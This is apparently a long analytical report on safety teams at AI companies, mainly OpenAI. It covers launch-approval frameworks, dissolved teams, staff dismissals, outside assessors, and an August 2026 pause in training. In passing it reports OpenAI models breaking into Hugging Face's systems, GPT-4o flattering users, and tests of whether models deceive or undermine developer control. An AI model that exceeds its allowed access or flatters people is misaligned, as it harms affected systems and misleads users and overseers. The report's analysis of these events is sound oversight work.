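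Anthropic divides safety work among several senior people. Jack Clark's institute includes the Frontier Red Team, and another co-founder, Chris Olah, has long led interpretability research. In October 2024 the company also made its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responsible for applying its rules on dangerous capabilities. This gave him a leading role both in making the models more capable and in judging when they had become too dangerous. Glaese's title at OpenAI combines the same two roles.

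Rohin Shah heads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, and councils of senior staff review the most serious risks. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the council on advanced AI in 2025. Journalists have written much less about reporting lines at Google DeepMind and Anthropic than at OpenAI, so outsiders cannot easily compare how many levels of management separate each company's safety leads from its chief executive.

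### Written rights to stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that might help kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the test results before a launch. It can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

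The group cannot stop the launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can make it without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The same executives choose the group's chair and decide how much money and staff to devote to carrying out the framework. They also appoint the group's members for one-year terms, so a member who objected to several launches in a row could lose the seat.

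Above the executives, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review a launch decision, and the board can reverse it. The Information reported that Altman was one of the committee's four members when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. He left it that September, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a stronger power for the committee, which can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

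OpenAI's directors hold the company's strongest written right to stop a launch, and they depend on staff to tell them when to use it. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework or ask for a summary of the test results, but neither delays a launch.

Under the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (Kaplan's role) decided together whether a model was safe enough to release, and told the board before going ahead. Google DeepMind's revised 2025 framework requires one or more of its councils to approve a plan when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. Under both policies, senior people chosen by the company make the decision, and the staff who run the tests supply the evidence.

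Anthropic also has an unusual form of outside control, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the company's stock-market filing, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, through a single special share.

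The Trust's control is less secure than its majority suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees agree. If that reading is right, Anthropic's safety staff have some formal power as voters, but they share it with all other employees. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

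### What became of OpenAI's safety teams

Between May 2024 and July 2026 OpenAI broke up three safety-related teams, and perhaps a fourth.

| Team | Ended | Where the staff went | What the leaders did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Other research teams | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | The chief economist's team and others | Miles Brundage left |
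| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Other teams | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist", then left in July |
| Preparedness | July 2026, disputed by OpenAI | Existing teams, by subject | Dylan Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI |

The AGI Readiness team had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. When Brundage left, the team's economic research moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024).

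Mission Alignment was a different kind of team from Superalignment, although TNW calls it the successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that it had seven employees and existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission. OpenAI probably lost little technical research by disbanding it. Achiam kept a senior-sounding title for about five months, apparently without the team he had led.

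The researchers mostly kept their jobs, so counting dissolved teams exaggerates the loss of safety work. But seven people scattered across seven teams have no shared leader who can ask for compute, hire people and defend the work when executives disagree with it, even if each is doing the same research as before.

Even where a team survived, its leader seldom stayed long. OpenAI removed the first head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, from the role in July 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that his replacement, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role the following spring to write code for healthcare products, describing himself as an intern. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, ran the team for about five months. None of the three lasted a year, which is little time to build the kind of standing that Sutskever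 had.

Commercial executives were leaving too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) mentions the chief revenue officer, who left after less than a year, and the former chief operating officer, alongside the heads of safety and ethics. High turnover among safety leaders is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI singled them out. Turnover could still hurt safety work more than sales, because a new head of safety has to persuade colleagues again which risks are worth a delay, while a new sales chief inherits targets that everyone understands.

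### Merging safety with research

Supporters of merging the two argue that safety researchers have most influence while a model is still in development. A team that finds a flaw in the training data three months before a launch might fix it in a week. If a separate team finds the same flaw in the final two weeks, the company may have to retrain the model and miss its launch date, so executives have a strong reason to play the flaw down. Chen wrote in the memo on the July reorganisation that OpenAI was training models faster and had shortened its release cycles, which leaves less time for a check at the end.

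A separate safety team can also become isolated. Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that keeping Superalignment apart from the rest of research might have been a mistake, partly because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude. TNW says central risk teams can turn into the place where colleagues file warnings and forget them. Shah's group at Google DeepMind, which works with the Gemini teams to get alignment changes into the released model, is an example of what supporters hope for.

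Critics worry about safety researchers who report to the head of research, because to delay a model they must ask the person responsible for it. That person may agree, but has to weigh the safety concerns against their own targets, and if they refuse, the disagreement may never reach the chief executive or the board. When risk work is also split by subject, one group may find that a model is good at hacking and another that it hides its reasoning, with no one responsible for putting the two findings together.

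The supporters are mainly concerned with influence over how a model is built, and the critics with influence over whether it is released. A company could provide both kinds of influence by embedding most safety researchers in the model teams and giving a small separate group the right to delay a launch. OpenAI has embedded researchers and a separate group, but that group can only advise.

Glaese was OpenAI's head of alignment before the merger, which complicates the critics' case because the company put someone from the field in charge of safety. But the arrangement depends heavily on that one person. OpenAI could replace Glaese with a researcher who had only worked on making models more capable without changing the organisation chart.

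### Whether safety work leads to promotion

A few safety researchers have risen to senior positions. Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. Jain led safety teams before replacing him, and Glaese went from head of alignment to running research and safety together. At Anthropic, Clark and Olah are senior and work on risks from AI, but they are founders and did not have to rise through ordinary promotion.

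These careers show only that safety staff can be promoted. Any company with a safety team needs someone to lead it, so it will always have at least one successful safety career to point to. To learn whether safety work slows promotion, outsiders would need the promotion rates of safety and capabilities researchers who started at the same level in the same year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish those rates or the career ladders that managers use to judge safety staff.

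Even accurate promotion rates could mislead if they left out people who had resigned. Suppose a company hires 50 safety researchers and 50 capabilities researchers at the same level. Three years later, it has promoted 10 in each group, while 15 safety researchers and 5 capabilities researchers have resigned without being promoted. Among those still at the company, 29% of the safety group and 22% of the capabilities group have been promoted. Among everyone hired, the rate is 20% for both groups.

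A safety researcher might be able to rise to head of a safety team but no further, if every higher post goes to people who have shipped models. Glaese's rise is the best counterexample at OpenAI, though the higher post also included responsibility for research.

### The August 2026 pause

OpenAI's decision to pause some training in August 2026 is the clearest recent case of a company putting a safety concern ahead of its schedule. The company had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

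After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It then let those jobs resume one by one under tighter controls.

In early August, tests of the unreleased model Astra gave OpenAI a second reason for caution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI stopped any work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls and told the White House it would delay the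 release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

OpenAI has not named the person who made these decisions. Under its framework, they belonged to Altman or someone he had chosen. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Glaese explained the new safeguards to reporters, which suggests the research leadership was closely involved but does not show who first asked for a pause.

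The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. But OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue. That is consistent with the rule if the controls it listed on 7 August met this requirement, or if the full halt did not apply when OpenAI merely could not rule out Critical ability. A stricter reader would say that OpenAI wrote the standard and judged that it had met it at almost the same time.

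The people bound by the framework can also change it. OpenAI was rewriting it by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes but can only recommend whether to adopt them. The 2025 version allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

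It is unclear how much of the pause was due to safety staff. They had an obvious way to influence the decision, because a test result triggered a rule the company had already published, and no one needed a veto. But the break-in had just embarrassed OpenAI, and the Financial Times reported, in a disputed account, that the company had split up the Preparedness team days before the finding on Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The same finding a year earlier, with no breach in the news, would have been a better test of safety staff's influence.

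One change at OpenAI gave ordinary staff more formal authority. The company's monitoring system now alerts the safety, security and research teams to likely violations of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is close to the right to refuse sign-off, although it applies to training runs and tests rather than launches. It is unclear who decides if safety staff want to stop a run and researchers want to continue.

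Anthropic did not announce a similar pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company's position was that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might make one necessary. The public record does not show whether Anthropic's safety staff had less to object to because the guardrails work, or whether the guardrails fall short and staff objected but were overruled.

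### Decisions made over objections

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so this is better evidence than a former employee's memory. The exchange concerned testing rather than a launch, and the two employees may not have been on a safety team.

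After the break-in, OpenAI expanded the same kind of monitoring at considerable cost. The argument for it had been available all along, but OpenAI acted on it only once the danger had become the company's most pressing problem. Salancik and Pfeffer expected power to shift in this way.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests had looked good, and people who tried the update had liked it. After release, the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its own published account, OpenAI called the decision to launch wrong and promised that such impressions from testers would block future launches even when the measured results were good.

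That admission is unusually reliable because it is against the company's interest. It also shows why objections can fail even when nobody is hostile to safety. The executives weighed measurements against a few people's unease, and they could not have known that the unease would prove more accurate. OpenAI did not name the person who approved the launch.

The evidence about GPT-4o's original release in May 2024 is more contested. The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team felt pressure to finish their tests in about a week, and that OpenAI had planned a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners.

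All these cases reached the public because something went wrong or somebody complained. If OpenAI's safety staff had raised 20 objections in a year and executives had accepted 18, outsiders would probably hear only about the two they rejected. Outsiders therefore can't tell from three such stories in three years whether the team usually wins or loses. A list of all objections and their outcomes, even with the technical details removed, would be far more informative than more of these stories.

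### The bargaining power of elite researchers

Some researchers influence their employers without formal authority, because the companies need to keep them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from October, describes a small group of scientists at OpenAI and other companies who challenge executives and shape policy. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep the best researchers, who are scarce and very highly paid.

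Curi's examples are mostly political. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company has since announced support for four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on safeguards against biological threats made with AI.

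OpenAI's spokesperson said instead that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions. Executives also had their own reasons to change course, since public hostility to AI was growing and some regulation looked inevitable. The researchers may have decided the outcome, or they may have pushed for a change that was already under way. A source close to the Trump administration, who disliked the result, also believed the researchers had power and credited them with "neutering" the company.

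It is doubtful that this power belongs to safety teams, because it comes from scarcity, and a scientist who makes models faster is at least as scarce as one who studies their risks. An enforcement analyst who finds a serious flaw has no comparable leverage, because the company can hire another analyst. Expertise in safety evidently did not make three safety researchers at OpenAI too valuable to lose. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company dismissed them in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an accusation they dispute.

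Elite researchers can also use their leverage for other ends. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman as chief executive. The board, the only body with formal authority to overrule him, gave way because the staff would have been hard to replace.

Safety teams do better when many colleagues elsewhere in the company share their concerns. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Jasmine Wang, one of the dismissed researchers, coined the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing AI development, and a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees made it popular. That is about twice the roughly 200 safety staff in Mentat's summary. A company would struggle to replace that many employees at once, though it can replace three researchers.

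### What the EU asks of companies

European rules may give safety teams influence that does not depend on scarcity. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published a month earlier, sets out a way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in full, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

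Commitment 8 of that chapter deals with the internal organisation of safety work, in three parts:

- Responsibility: the company defines who oversees serious risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who checks that it is adequate.
- Resources: its governing bodies make sure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- Risk culture: leaders set an example, employees can challenge decisions, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and the company does not retaliate against people who report concerns.

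The Code's part on responsibility bears on the argument over merging safety with research. Officials will presume an arrangement is adequate if the heads of research or product manage the risks that their own work creates, and a different executive, who is not responsible for research or product development, monitors them. A vice president of research and safety could not fill the monitoring role. OpenAI may have given that role to someone else, and the Code allows other arrangements, but the merger alone would not qualify for the presumption.

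Only the resources part of these rules deals with what staff counts and compute shares measure, and it sets no minimum. A company has to provide resources appropriate to the risk, so 1% of its compute could be enough for one developer while 10% could be too little for another. A company that promised its safety team 20% of its compute and delivered 2% would not automatically be in breach.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company has the same legal duties either way, but if it doesn't sign, it must show in some other way that it meets them. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and a California law on frontier AI.

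Signatories also have to give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, and the Commission can demand more information from any developer the Act covers. European officials could therefore ask for the headcounts, budgets and compute logs that companies have shared with no one else, but the officials would not have to publish the answers.

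## What departing, dismissed and remaining staff report

European officials may never publish what they learn, so the most detailed public accounts of work in safety teams come from people who have worked in AI companies. Former staff can describe what advertisements and filings leave out, such as whose objections executives ignored and whose requests for computing power they refused. News reports often mix these complaints with general alarm about AI, but a researcher may believe that AI could kill everyone and still think that the company funds its safety team well and listens to it.

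### Complaints about resources

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the best-known complaint when he resigned in May 2024, saying the team had struggled for compute. That claim is specific enough to check, and other people close to the team later supported it. Sam Altman replied publicly that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do and that the company was committed to doing it, but he did not say whether the team had been short of compute.

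In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified about the team. Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which he claims that the company abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Campbell said OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve the team, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her focus on the same work, so she left.

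Most researchers kept their jobs when OpenAI reorganised its safety teams, but Campbell's account suggests that some could have stayed only by giving up their research topic. A headcount would not show that loss if someone from her team moved to product testing and still counted as safety staff.

Asked under cross-examination whether she understood that AI development needs massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI gets through its deals with Microsoft, Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's point is stronger against Leike's complaint than against hers, because a company without commercial income would struggle to afford his team's plan for an automated researcher, while her team's work took far less compute.

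Testimony under oath is better evidence than an interview because lying is a crime and opposing lawyers can question the witness, but witnesses can still misremember and reporters can still make mistakes. The Mendocino Voice reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband Superalignment. However, Morris (2024) wrote in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* on 28 May that Altman had dismantled OpenAI's AI safety team weeks earlier. The mistake could be Campbell's or the reporter's, and it barely affects her main point.

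David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. In an Atlantic essay that October, he argued that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He averaged one launch every three and a half months, and OpenAI may have had other launches that he didn't handle.

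OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Both it and Robinson could be right, since a company can add safeguards every few months without giving its staff enough time to check that they work. Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wanted OpenAI to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. If he is right, higher pay or more computing power would do little for safety staff unless OpenAI also gave them more time between launches.

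### Complaints about influence

Leike also said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Fortune reported. This complaint about influence is harder to check than his claim about compute because it doesn't identify a decision that went against safety staff.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2024) that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over which research on the risks of very advanced AI was appropriate to publish. He said this had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish such research. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. If he is right, a fall in OpenAI's safety publications could mean that safety staff had lost influence.

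Witnesses in the Musk trial also testified about OpenAI's board. Campbell worried that the directors who joined after Altman's reinstatement in November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. Natasha McCauley, a director who resigned then, said in a video deposition that the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. A board that cannot rely on its information may not know when safety staff have objected. But McCauley had supported Altman's dismissal, which was reversed, and has an interest in showing that the board was right.

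Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. He asked David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that this was true. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer did not know whether Altman had done it, so his opinion is not evidence of a safety failure.

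Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to act on their values under pressure. That hints at a lack of influence, but he did not describe a launch that went ahead over his objections or a request that executives refused. Much of the letter was about wider dangers in the world and his own plans. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been in charge of safety for the whole company.

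### Warnings about AI itself

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than Sharma's, but it is much weaker evidence about safety teams. Coxon did capabilities work on the pretraining team, which builds the company's base models. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reports that Coxon left over the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He objected to companies building such systems at all, and a better-paid safety team would not have resolved that objection.

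Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He personally estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so nobody could dismiss his view as a former employee's bitterness. But his post did not complain about compute, staffing or executives ignoring his team.

Hubinger's post is also some evidence that senior safety staff at Anthropic can express alarm in public. Junior staff, who are easier to replace, may feel less free to do so.

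### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni about a week before they published a letter to its oversight bodies on 8 October 2026. The company said in a post that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but gave no further details.

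The researchers told NPR that these reasons were pretexts. Each of them describes a different event:

- Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He was the technical contact for that investigation and says that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an OpenAI computer error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.
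- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Wang's and Balesni's accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers and side with the researchers.

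The two sides may disagree less about what the researchers did than about whether OpenAI allowed it. Both accounts would be partly true if a researcher broke a written rule that managers had ignored for years. Korbak and colleagues make a similar point in their letter, complaining that OpenAI had treated the same conduct as normal a month earlier.

To decide between the accounts, outsiders would need to know what the policy said in September, what the messages and emails in question said, and what happened to other staff who did the same things. The dismissed researchers' account would become much more likely if OpenAI had only warned capabilities researchers for similar lapses, while OpenAI's account would become much more likely if it had dismissed them too.

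The letter also claims that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This claim is second-hand, since the three signatories no longer work at OpenAI. It is plausible whichever side is right about the dismissals, because employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say have good reason to be very cautious.

### Earlier dismissals

OpenAI gave a similar reason, alleged leaks, for dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time, in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that the dismissals followed a power struggle and that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman.

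Aschenbrenner denied having done anything unusual. According to his account, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the company searched all his communications to find the alleged leak. It also objected that he had told a think tank and a friend that advanced AI would probably become a government project. Aschenbrenner said such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and several dozen former colleagues reportedly agreed. Mowshowitz believed him and had seen no denial, but companies may stay silent about personnel disputes on their lawyers' advice.

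OpenAI has now dismissed five researchers with a background in safety over confidential information in about two and a half years. The pattern looks suspicious, but even if OpenAI enforced its rules evenly, it would probably catch more safety researchers, because they have more reason than most colleagues to talk to the outside testers and academics who do much of the same work. Those contacts would also make it easy to find a pretext for dismissing a safety researcher whom executives disliked.

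Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, had opposed a planned feature that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT, The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026. OpenAI later dismissed her, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and the company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The public evidence does not settle whether she discriminated against him or whether her objection led to her dismissal.

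### What a list of departures can show

A list of departures usually leaves out how many safety staff stayed and how quickly other staff were leaving. In this invented example, a company starts the year with 60 safety researchers and 600 capabilities researchers.

| | Safety researchers | Capabilities researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 60 | 600 |
| Left during the year | 12 | 90 |
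| Attrition rate | 20% | 15% |
| Departures that journalists reported | 8 | 9 |

Journalists cover most departures of safety researchers from AI companies, because they consider them news, but only a tenth of other departures. A reader who counted the news stories would think that nearly half the people leaving worked on safety, when only 12 out of 102 did, or about 12%. Dividing the reported departures by staff numbers would suggest that safety researchers were leaving at almost nine times the rate of other staff, although the real rate is only a third higher.

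Even that difference could be due to chance. If every safety researcher had the same 15% chance of leaving as everyone else, a team of 60 would still lose 12 or more people in about 18% of years. Several years of data, or the same pattern at several companies, would be much more convincing.

Figures on departures are incomplete. The Decoder, citing Vox, counted at least seven people working on the safety of very advanced AI who left OpenAI between November 2023 and May 2024. Of those it identified, five resigned and OpenAI dismissed two. Seven would be 28% of the roughly 25 people on the Superalignment team, but some of the seven worked elsewhere in the company, so the team's actual departure rate was lower.

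Fortune later reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, most of them within a few months. A share of the whole group is more informative than a list of names, but it is unclear who counted as safety-focused. Safety staff probably left at a higher rate than capabilities staff that year, since OpenAI could hardly have kept releasing new models as it did if half the people building them had also left in those months. The size of the difference is unknown.

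That period began with the failed attempt to remove Altman, so it is a poor guide to other years or companies. Other parts of OpenAI have lost senior staff too. The Next Web reported that the company lost its product chief, the head of its video generator Sora and a technology chief for its business customers on a single day in April 2026.

Where people go next can help explain why they left. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company, which suggests that they still wanted to work on safety but preferred to do it elsewhere. But Korbak and Dylan Scandinaro, who ran the Preparedness team, both worked at Anthropic before OpenAI. The net flow of safety researchers between two companies would be a useful measure of which one they think treats safety better, as long as neither paid more.

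### Why leavers and stayers give different accounts

People who resign are not a random sample of their team. Suppose that 10 members of a 50-person safety team think it has too few resources and 40 are satisfied. Over a year, 5 of the dissatisfied members and 2 of the satisfied ones leave. A journalist who interviews all seven leavers finds that 71% complain about resources, while an auditor who interviews the 43 remaining members finds that 12% do. The true figure at the start of the year was 20%, so the journalist's figure is far too high and the auditor's is somewhat too low.

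The auditor's result could be even lower if some of the remaining five are afraid to complain. They might fear losing their jobs and the shares they have not yet received. The engineer in the first section who joined before the share price quadrupled would, by leaving after one year, forfeit three years of shares now worth $800,000 per year, or $2.4 million in total.

Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened to take away employees' vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper obtained the company's exit agreement, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced part of her account. The agreement banned former employees from ever criticising OpenAI and from admitting that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars. In the same example, the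 engineer would have risked another $800,000 for the year already worked.

After Piper's report, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, the threat could have kept people quiet, so the silence of those who left before May 2024 is not evidence that they were content. Public criticism could also have risen after that date because leavers were freer to speak, even if safety teams were treated no worse than before.

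In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), OpenAI promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and asks them to use the company's own channels. The policy would not obviously help someone in Korbak's position, because OpenAI says it dismissed him for mishandling information, not for raising a concern.

### What remaining staff say in public

Despite these risks, 394 OpenAI employees publicly signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI development, too many for the company to dismiss as a few discontented people. But the petition was about government support for slowing AI, so signing it is weak evidence of whether an employee's own team had enough compute. The employees also signed two months before the October dismissals, and fewer might do so now.

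Rohin Shah's explanation of why Google DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at once is more relevant to safety teams' influence. A former employee might have described the same slowness as neglect. Shah knows the technical reasons better than an outsider could, but he has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the executives who fund his team.

### Interviews by outside assessors

Outsiders who could interview current staff in confidence would avoid some of these biases. In September 2026 Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the evaluators could talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work they were assessing.

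Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

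*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also limit what Apollo can publish. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep out evidence that only employees have. If a researcher told Apollo that an executive had dismissed a warning in a meeting, and there was no written record, Apollo could not publish the claim without OpenAI's confirmation.

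The pilots are also about models rather than the people who test them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Assessors might hear about compute shortages or overruled objections, but none of these plans includes studying either.

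A few changes would make the interviews far more useful for judging how OpenAI treats its safety staff. Assessors could choose employees at random from both safety and capabilities teams, so that taking part would not mark anyone as a critic. They could ask everyone how much of their requested compute they received and what happened the last time they objected to a decision. If assessors published only the totals for each group, OpenAI would not need to confirm individual stories and would find it harder to work out who complained. This protection has mattered more since October, because any employee assessors now ask for an interview will know what happened to METR's last technical contact.

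## Interview and field studies of ethics, compliance and safety staff

Until assessors ask safety staff such questions, the closest evidence is research on people with similar jobs elsewhere, including AI ethics staff, compliance officers, software testers and workplace-safety managers. They all work in control functions, meaning internal units that check or limit the work of others. Many had trouble influencing more powerful colleagues, though some succeeded without high pay or rank.

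### Ethics staff at technology companies

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars, but did not observe anyone at work inside a company. They approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may overrepresent people with a grievance and miss those who were too afraid to tell the most damaging stories.

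Most of the ethics staff found their colleagues friendly and willing to help. The staff's main complaint was that senior managers did not back them. One said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, so ethics staff who wanted to relabel a faulty dataset might have to persuade a product team to pay for it.

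Speaking up could also be risky. A man the researchers call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem around the time of a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. He thought ethics staff were often too junior for that responsibility.

Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is so small that even if the researchers had chosen it at random, the true share of product managers who had heard of such a team could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

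Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners at major companies about which structures helped or hindered their work on responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. Their study is one of 161 reviewed by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. The review cites it among studies that found responsible AI jobs insecure, and among those in which practitioners said colleagues avoided the work and chose projects with more resources.

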